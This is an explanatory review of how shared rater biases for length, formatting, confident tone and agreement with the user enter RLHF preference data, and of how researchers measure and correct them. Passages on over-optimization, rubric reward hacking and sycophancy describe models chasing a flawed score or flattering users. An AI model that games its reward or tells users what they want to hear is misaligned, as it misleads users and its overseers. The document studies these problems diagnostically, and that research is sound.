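# Systematic rater biases in human feedback data: how they enter, why they surface late, and how they are repaired

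## How human comparisons train a language model

Developers train chatbots partly on human judgement. A person reads two or more answers to the same request and picks the better one. After collecting many thousands of these choices, the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people who choose are called raters, annotators or labelers. Many raters tend to prefer answers that are longer, more neatly formatted or more agreeable, and a tendency that many raters share (a systematic bias) can pass into the model.

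When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022, it wrote that the model was often too wordy and overused certain phrases (OpenAI, 2022). It attributed this to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to over-optimization, which happens when a model is trained so hard on an imperfect measure of quality that the measure keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. OpenAI gave no measurements, so the post doesn't settle how much each contributed. The post concerned a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and ChatGPT has changed substantially since, according to a banner on the page. But it is a developer's own account of a rater habit turning into a product flaw, and outsiders can follow most of the steps in between because OpenAI had published detailed descriptions of the nearly identical methods it used for an earlier model, InstructGPT.

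### From prompt to release

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model that had only learned to continue text. They collected prompts, which are requests of the kind a user might type. Raters wrote the first prompts, but most came from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Raters also wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the reference model, which was the starting point for the later training steps.

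For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine sampled answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons from the same ranking aren't independent, and when the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

Annotation guidelines, the written instructions on what to reward and penalise, guided the raters' choices, and OpenAI's researchers answered questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

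Other developers collect comparisons in other forms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes five- or eight-point scales on which raters mark how much better one answer is than the other. Developers often discard this detail and keep only which answer the rater preferred. Lambert also stresses that the preferred answer need not be good, only better than the other, and both may be wrong.

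The result is a preference dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) write each entry as $(p, r_A, r_B, y)$, where $p$ is a prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are two answers, and $y$ is a label for the winner. Raters usually control only the label, while a language model typically generates the answers. A dataset can capture a preference about a feature only if the answers being compared differ in that feature. If no answer in the collection contains an emoji, the labels hold no information about whether raters like emojis.

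The developer uses the dataset to build a reward model, which scores answers as raters would, and then trains the language model, called the policy, to get high scores. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this last stage and needed no human labels for them, because the reward model scored the answers. A developer can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the updated policy's answers and fitting a new reward model.

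Raters also evaluate the model before release. The main metric for InstructGPT was how often raters preferred its answers, and they preferred the largest version over GPT-3 85% of the time. So people with much the same habits supplied the training signal and graded the result. After release, users can provide another source of feedback by reacting to the model's answers.

### Who the raters are

About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of these contractors and the researchers, a much narrower target than "human values". They also noted that the raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

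Other datasets come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and from unpaid users. Visitors to Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, compare answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. Users of ordinary chatbots contribute when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or when they choose between two answers shown in the app. According to Lambert, some companies train on these clicks and others use them only to compare models.

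The people paid to train language models are now more highly qualified. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among those training the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives attorneys' pay in its headline. Lawyers should make fewer mistakes about the law than crowdworkers, but they may still prefer long, tidy answers.

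### Turning choices into scores

To get from choices to scores, a developer has to assume something about how the two relate. The popular assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, a single number for each answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose $r(A) = 2$ and $r(B) = 1$. Then $\sigma(2 - 1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

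Training uses the formula to infer $r$ from the recorded choices. The developer adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$ averaged over the dataset. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and the surprising choice, B, changes the scores more.

This calculation does not include raters' reasons for their choices. Suppose that when two answers are equally correct, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then has a length bias, giving the longer answer an extra $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ of reward for words that add nothing.

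Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had just memorised the quirks of individual raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out raters 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned was common to the raters. However, the test does little to distinguish shared biases from shared good judgment, because both would carry over to the left-out raters.

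### Training the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no restraint, the policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

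where the KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In the ideal solution, each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ keeps its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the total is 1. A small $\beta$ therefore lets even a modest bonus shift the odds a good deal. The penalty limits how far the policy travels, but it doesn't correct the direction. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality and found that the penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score reached at a given distance from the start.

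Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the ideal solution above and solved it for the reward, which comes out as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences between two answers to one prompt, that term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_w$ for the winning answer and $y_l$ for the losing one:

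$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each update in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and does so more strongly when the policy's implied rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. DPO is much simpler to run, but it trains on the same labels, with any biases they carry. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-type methods also over-optimize, and that smaller models are more strongly drawn to simple features such as length.

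Best-of-n sampling does not change the model's weights. The reference model writes $n$ answers, a reward model ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the selected answer beats a single ordinary answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 80% for $n = 4$. They also showed that the KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\log(n) - (n-1)/n$, or about 0.64 for $n = 4$; earlier papers had taken this upper bound for the exact value. Best-of-n therefore stays fairly close to the reference model for small $n$, but it still passes on the reward model's biases. If four answers are equally good and the reward model favors length, the user always gets the longest.

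### Random error and systematic bias

Some rater mistakes are harmless in bulk because they point in different directions and cancel out. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and each rater independently picks A with a probability of 60%. A majority vote of 11 raters is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose B is the longer but worse answer, 60% of raters favour the longer answer whatever its merits, and the other 40% pick the better one. Adding raters then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A single randomly chosen rater is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 raters about 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 98% of the time.

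Agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the two cases either, because two randomly chosen raters agree 52% of the time in both ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high, but it could come from shared good judgement, shared bad habits or a mixture.

A larger dataset runs into the same limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a formula that links the quality of the trained policy to the amount of preference data and the KL divergence allowed, and it fitted the paper's experiments with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. But the labels in those experiments came from a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. Because that model also defined what counted as good, its labels could be noisy but could not share a bias away from the truth, as human labels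 might.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers train directly on the result. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that skipped RLHF because every prompt in its reinforcement learning stage could be checked automatically, which avoided the need for a reward model and its noise. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) makes training on automatically checked rewards the main stage and adds RLHF later to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. This division seems natural because a program cannot verify most open-ended helpfulness, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) concedes in a strong case for checkable rewards.

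AI graders do part of this work. Often the developer gives the grader a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and combines its verdicts into a reward, so training depends heavily on the grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with weak graders the training reward kept climbing while the score from a reference panel levelled off. This is over-optimization again, with a different grader. People still take part in the process. A Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes professionals writing ideal answers and detailed criteria for Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 people work for it each week.

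Human comparisons also help train some AI graders. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a language model to reason about two answers and then score them, using human-labelled comparisons from its HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from Arena and some synthetic safety data. This grader supplied the reward for an RLHF stage between two rounds of training with automatically checked answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused this data mix, so a bias in those votes could affect more than one model. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest models.

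## How rater habits get into the labels

A rater can see at a glance which of two answers is longer, which has headings and which sounds more confident. Checking whether either is true takes one or more searches, and raters always have more pairs to judge. They can easily end up judging the answers by these visible features and guessing whether they are accurate. Habits also enter where the guidelines leave a choice open, through who the raters are, and possibly through their working conditions.

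### Judging by what is easy to see

The main experiments on whether a confident tone hides mistakes are in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Five language models answered how-to questions, wrote product descriptions and summarised news articles. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the model to sound either authoritative or cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Paid participants recruited through the site Prolific marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

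| Tone of the answers | Share marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Share marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order is backwards, with the fewest errors found in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so the differences between their three figures could partly be chance. They also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for sampling error to explain. The cautious answers did better partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

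The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error. Anyone who looked everything up would have earned less per hour.

An earlier experiment in the same paper measured how much different errors affect an overall score. One group marked errors in 900 answers, and another scored the same answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers also slipped in answers that belonged to a different request. Raters rightly marked these down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of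 the request. A bad overall impression apparently affected how they judged the facts.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with several minor ones, with several major ones, with a learner's spelling mistakes, and with a learner's grammatical mistakes. Each answer came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The major errors weren't subtle. For example, one answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

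Wu and Aji had 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judge 5,280 comparisons. The workers had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Twenty better-qualified raters, all with at least a master's degree, judged 200 of the same comparisons. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where everyone starts at 1000 and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

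| Version of the answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 832 |

The crowd raters ranked long answers full of major errors above short correct ones. The long answers' 55-point lead means they win about 58% of the time against the short ones, counting a tie as half a win. With expert raters, the short correct answers win about 69% of the time. The expert ratings are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 comparisons.

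The crowd rated long wrong answers above short correct ones, which a preference for length would explain. The ratings also all sit close to 1000, which could mean that many workers clicked more or less at random, but random clicking would only squeeze the ratings together, not produce that ranking. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy separately, the crowd still gave short answers with major errors nearly the same rating (955) as short correct ones (963). Many raters seem to have missed the errors, so they were not simply trading accuracy for length.

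Both experiments used models that are now outdated, and many of today's raters are specialists who would catch more errors. But current models' errors are usually harder to spot than the ten cups of coffee, and a hurried rater may well miss a larger share of them. We can't tell from either experiment how these two changes balance out.

### Gaps in the guidelines

A rater who checks every fact must still choose between a correct 50-word answer and a correct 350-word one. If the guidelines don't cover length, the rater chooses by personal taste. Hosking and colleagues' raters had little else to guide their overall scores, because the instructions asked how happy they would personally be to receive each answer.

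Much of the disagreement among raters comes from differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair. After setting aside cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

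| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Fact-checking can't determine which is better, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to individual taste rather than rater error.

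Disagreement like this can coexist with a shared bias, for example when 60% of raters favour longer responses. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, which removes the minority's preference from the data.

Guidelines can also conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrow the legal idea of discretion, the latitude a judge has when principles conflict or don't settle a case. In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. A rater might want the model to be accurate, to refer the user to a doctor and to avoid causing anxiety, and will choose an answer based on which of these they put first. The label shows the choice but not the ranking behind it. In two widely used safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues found that raters had wide discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

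Longer guidelines are an obvious remedy, and instructions change what raters attend to. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first gone through a list of possible errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than other people's scores did. But raters may not apply the detail they are given. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes human raters who sorted conversations into categories of harm using detailed written definitions. They skipped the decision steps in the definitions when they flagged death threats with no identifiable target and political criticism of public figures. They also tended to choose one category when several could apply. Better training would probably reduce the first problem, according to the paper, but the definitions change too often to retrain everyone each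 time. These raters were classifying conversations rather than comparing answers, but reacting to an alarming phrase is much the same shortcut as reacting to an answer's length.

### Working conditions and unstable judgements

The same person may also judge differently on a bad day. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a preprint from July 2026 revised that September, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material shifts what raters reward. Specifically, they guess that strained raters come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. They haven't measured any such effect, but they offer a set of predictions and a procedure for looking for it.

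The reasoning behind it is simple enough to check. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability that they pick the comforting answer by $\delta$. If $p_0$ is the probability without strain, the probability across the whole dataset becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47. A reward model that fits this split exactly gives the comforting answer about 0.12 extra reward. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

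Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of material may also shift their judgments together. The standard correction for grouped data divides the number of raters by $1 + (n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. Treating all 1,000 as independent therefore greatly overstates how certain the results are, though the correlation doesn't make the average shift any larger.

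Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, and there is little from people who compare chatbot answers. The most direct test would follow individual raters to see whether their preference for validating answers grows with exposure, but only developers and their contractors hold the records this requires. The planned pilot uses public versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to check whether the proposed measures of emotional tone work. Even a clear result wouldn't show that rater strain was the cause. The hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the guidelines.

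The evidence that individual judgements are unstable is better, though it doesn't link the instability to stress. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words.

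Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such swings aren't random, so they can't be counted on to average out. Their evidence is that in one dataset, the less consistent half of the raters rated requests as less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests.

The published figure of 18.6% is based on PluriHarms, a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built to study disagreement. One hundred people rated all 150 requests and were told to rely on their own values and judgement. Most of the requests were borderline by design, and verdicts on such cases flip easily. Ghafouri and colleagues drew panels of five raters and called a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half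 of raters changed 17 verdicts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure seems to come from adding the two numbers, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but the 11 changes come from keeping the inconsistent raters rather than removing them. The filter therefore changes 17 verdicts out of 150, or about 11%, and it removes half the raters. It would also help to know how many verdicts change when a random half is removed.

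The measure of inconsistency is debatable too. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of requests. But requests on one topic can range from innocent to dangerous, so a person who judged each request purely by its danger could look as inconsistent as someone answering at random. It is therefore hard to say that the stricter, "consistent" half was right. The study does support the claim that the choice of which raters to keep can move the labels in a particular direction. However, these labels are harm scores for requests, not choices between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

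### Votes from volunteers

Public voting sites neither pay their raters nor give them detailed guidelines. One of them is compar:IA, which the French government launched in October 2024 to collect preferences in French. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers side by side and votes, without creating an account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), who run the site, report in *compar:IA* that it had gathered more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

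Their account of what may sway voters is unusually frank, but it is an operator's judgement, not a measurement. Answers that are longer, more confident, chattier or fuller of emojis may beat concise or cautious ones with equally good information. Some visitors may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. Unlike the crowdworkers in the 2023 experiments, they don't lose money by reading slowly, but they aren't rewarded for it either.

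Termignon and colleagues suspect that people see a fast model as more fluent or reliable and penalize a slow one for its delay, whatever the answers contain. If so, a reward model could learn to favor features of the faster models' writing, such as a turn of phrase they happen to share, because its input includes the text of an answer but not the time it took to arrive.

The voters are also self-selected. They are probably more interested in AI than the average chatbot user, and the site's outreach through schools and universities reinforces this. Because compar:IA collects no demographic data, nobody can reweight the votes to match the general population. Some of the data is used to train models, which eight of the 25 people who answered a survey about their use of it mentioned. On a larger scale, NVIDIA used Arena votes to train its AI grader.

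### Shared backgrounds and agreement statistics

Paid raters aren't a random sample of humanity. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise earlier research which found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Public information about the companies that supply raters is incomplete, so it is hard to say how far this holds for the raters used for any particular commercial model.

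In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that people who used social media more, or had more experience of online abuse, gave higher harm scores. More educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, while the content of the requests explained 27%. A rater's background is therefore a weak predictor of any single score, but even small differences don't average out when the developer recruits mostly from one group.

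Developers usually check labels by measuring how often raters agree. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback methods, lists the usual statistics: Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

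Suppose two raters always pick the longer answer, which appears on the left half the time. They agree on every pair, chance agreement is 50%, and their kappa is 1. Two raters who always pick the more accurate answer would also have a kappa of 1.

A low kappa doesn't rule out a shared bias either. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters prefer a longer but worse answer, kappa is only 0.04 if chance agreement is again 50%, yet the majority of a large panel almost always picks the worse answer. Agreement in real preference data is often modest. Zhang and colleagues report a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near-agreement, with values of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters could share almost any degree of preference for length and still produce those values.

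Agreement on rare errors is especially easy to misread. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues reported good agreement on factual errors, 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Yet in their second experiment, crowdworkers flagged 4.3% of ordinary answers where the researchers flagged 20.3%. These results can both hold because raters who leave most answers unflagged will agree on most answers, even if they never flag the same error. For example, two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers will agree about 90% of the time, and their AC1 will also be about 0.9.

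Comparing raters with an outside standard is more informative, provided one looks at the direction of the differences. Wu and Aji found a kappa of only 0.08 between the crowd and the experts, but carelessness alone could produce that. The crowd also ranked long wrong answers above short correct ones, while the experts did the reverse, which is evidence of a bias.

Developers can also show raters the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They recommend it as a cheap way to find people who answer at random, but note that it can't catch someone who consistently misreads a criterion, for instance by taking "helpful" to mean "informative". It would also miss a rater who always picks the longer answer, because that rater would choose the same answer both times.

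## What raters favour, and how it is measured

The simplest way to find out whether raters like long answers is to count how often the longer one wins. But longer answers may also be more accurate, or come from better models, so a high count doesn't settle the matter. Researchers therefore use regression, which estimates the effect of one difference between two answers while holding the other measured differences constant. The usual version builds on the Bradley–Terry model:

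$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \dots)$$

Each $d$ measures how much more of some feature A has than B, and each weight $w$ is estimated from the raters' choices. Suppose $d_1$ is 1 if A is longer and −1 if B is longer, $d_2$ does the same for accuracy, and the estimated weights are 0.4 and 0.8. A longer answer then beats an equally accurate shorter one 60% of the time. If it is also more accurate, it wins 77% of the time. If the longer answer in a dataset were always the more accurate one, only the 77% win rate would be observed, and no regression could determine how much each feature contributed to it.

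### Style control on Arena

The best-known use of this method is on the voting site Arena, which was called LMArena for a time. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, ranked above several much larger ones. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, reviews the model's contests with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reports that GPT-4o-mini used a lot of lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

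LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tested the part about style. Arena normally gives each model a score, $\beta$, and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group added four style features: length, and the number of headers, lists and bold passages written in Markdown, a simple code for formatting text. The prediction became

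$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalised}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

where $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in answer A and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters give it. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (word fragments) differ by 0.02 before normalising, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

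Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual for normalised features, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists and the regression attributed some of the effect of length to them. The weight on any one feature therefore depends on which others are in the regression.

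The scores $\beta$ now estimate how models would rank if their answers were alike in length and formatting. Several models moved a long way.

| Model | Overall rank before | Overall rank after | Hard-prompt rank before | Hard-prompt rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
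| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Models can share a rank, so these ranks are coarse. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change and it gained only one place on hard prompts. ChatGPT's main model of the time stayed first throughout, so a model could rank first without relying on a heavy style.

A regression that holds length constant can remove some of the credit for quality along with the credit for extra words. LMSYS gave the example of an answer that works through a problem step by step, which makes it longer and may also make it better. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would separate the effect of length from that of quality.

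In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it won't. These win rates don't control for anything else, so part of the gap could arise because better models also sound more cheerful. But a positive tone still had a strong effect in a regression that included the models' scores. With all the controls in place, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

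LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, describes the style weights as fairly stable over time. The weights do differ between tasks. In August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry score on its leaderboard for models with web search, because style affected votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This implies that style control had become the default for ordinary chat.

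The list of controls keeps growing. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Arena found that voters in these contests leaned towards the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. It added a feature to its regression for each of these biases. Scale AI's rival leaderboard controls for loading time as well as length and Markdown, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). Controlling for loading time would address the penalty for slow models that compar:IA's operators suspected.

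### Agreement with the user

Flattery is harder for a program to count than words or headers, so Sharma and colleagues used a language model to label answers in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022 to train helpful and harmless assistants. GPT-4 recorded how the two answers in each pair differed on features such as truthfulness, friendliness, writing quality and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the raters' choices from these labels.

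Matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred. Between two answers GPT-4 judged equally truthful, the one that agreed with the user tended to win. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, so the result doesn't mean that raters preferred agreement to truth. The regression predicted choices it hadn't seen about 71% of the time, roughly as well as a large model trained directly on the same data, so the list of features can't have missed much.

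The preference for answers that match the user's beliefs is easy to understand in this dataset, because the raters were the users themselves. Someone judging a stranger's conversation might care less. Sharma and colleagues also asked people to choose between a correct answer and a persuasive one that endorsed a misconception, and people chose the persuasive answer often enough to matter. The dataset is four years old and its answers came from much weaker models, so the exact weights are mostly of historical interest.

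### Letting the data propose the features

Sharma and colleagues suspected that raters favour agreement, so they tested for it. This approach misses biases that nobody suspects. Movva and colleagues built a three-step method, named WIMHF after the title of their paper, to identify possible biases from the data.

An embedding model first turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. Subtracting B's numbers from A's describes how the two answers differ, but not in a form that a person can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference from 32 features, of which only about four may be active for any one pair. This restriction forces the network to find differences that recur across many pairs. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. When Movva and colleagues tried more features, the extra ones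 were mostly redundant and didn't improve predictions of the raters' choices.

The features still have no names after this step, so GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the two answers, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 pairs that GPT-5 didn't see, and the best description is kept only if those judgements correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset get a description that passes.

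The last step is a logistic regression of the raters' choices on each feature, holding the difference in word count constant. Movva and colleagues express the result as a change in win rate, which is how often A wins when A has more of the feature minus how often A wins when B has more of it. A change of +19 points therefore means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time and loses about 40%, not that it wins 69% of the time.

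The first two steps find the features on which a dataset's answers differ, without using the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call these features the dataset's measurable preferences. The third step finds the expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer raters choose.

Raters' choices can reveal a preference only if the answers they compare differ in that respect. The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. Community Alignment had one model write four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed mainly in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM's raters may have had equally strong views on luxury travel, but their choices could hardly reveal them.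 Developers can check the answers for such gaps before paying for labels.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some results for five of them. The Reddit data consists of comments written by people, with readers' upvotes as the choices.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
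|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
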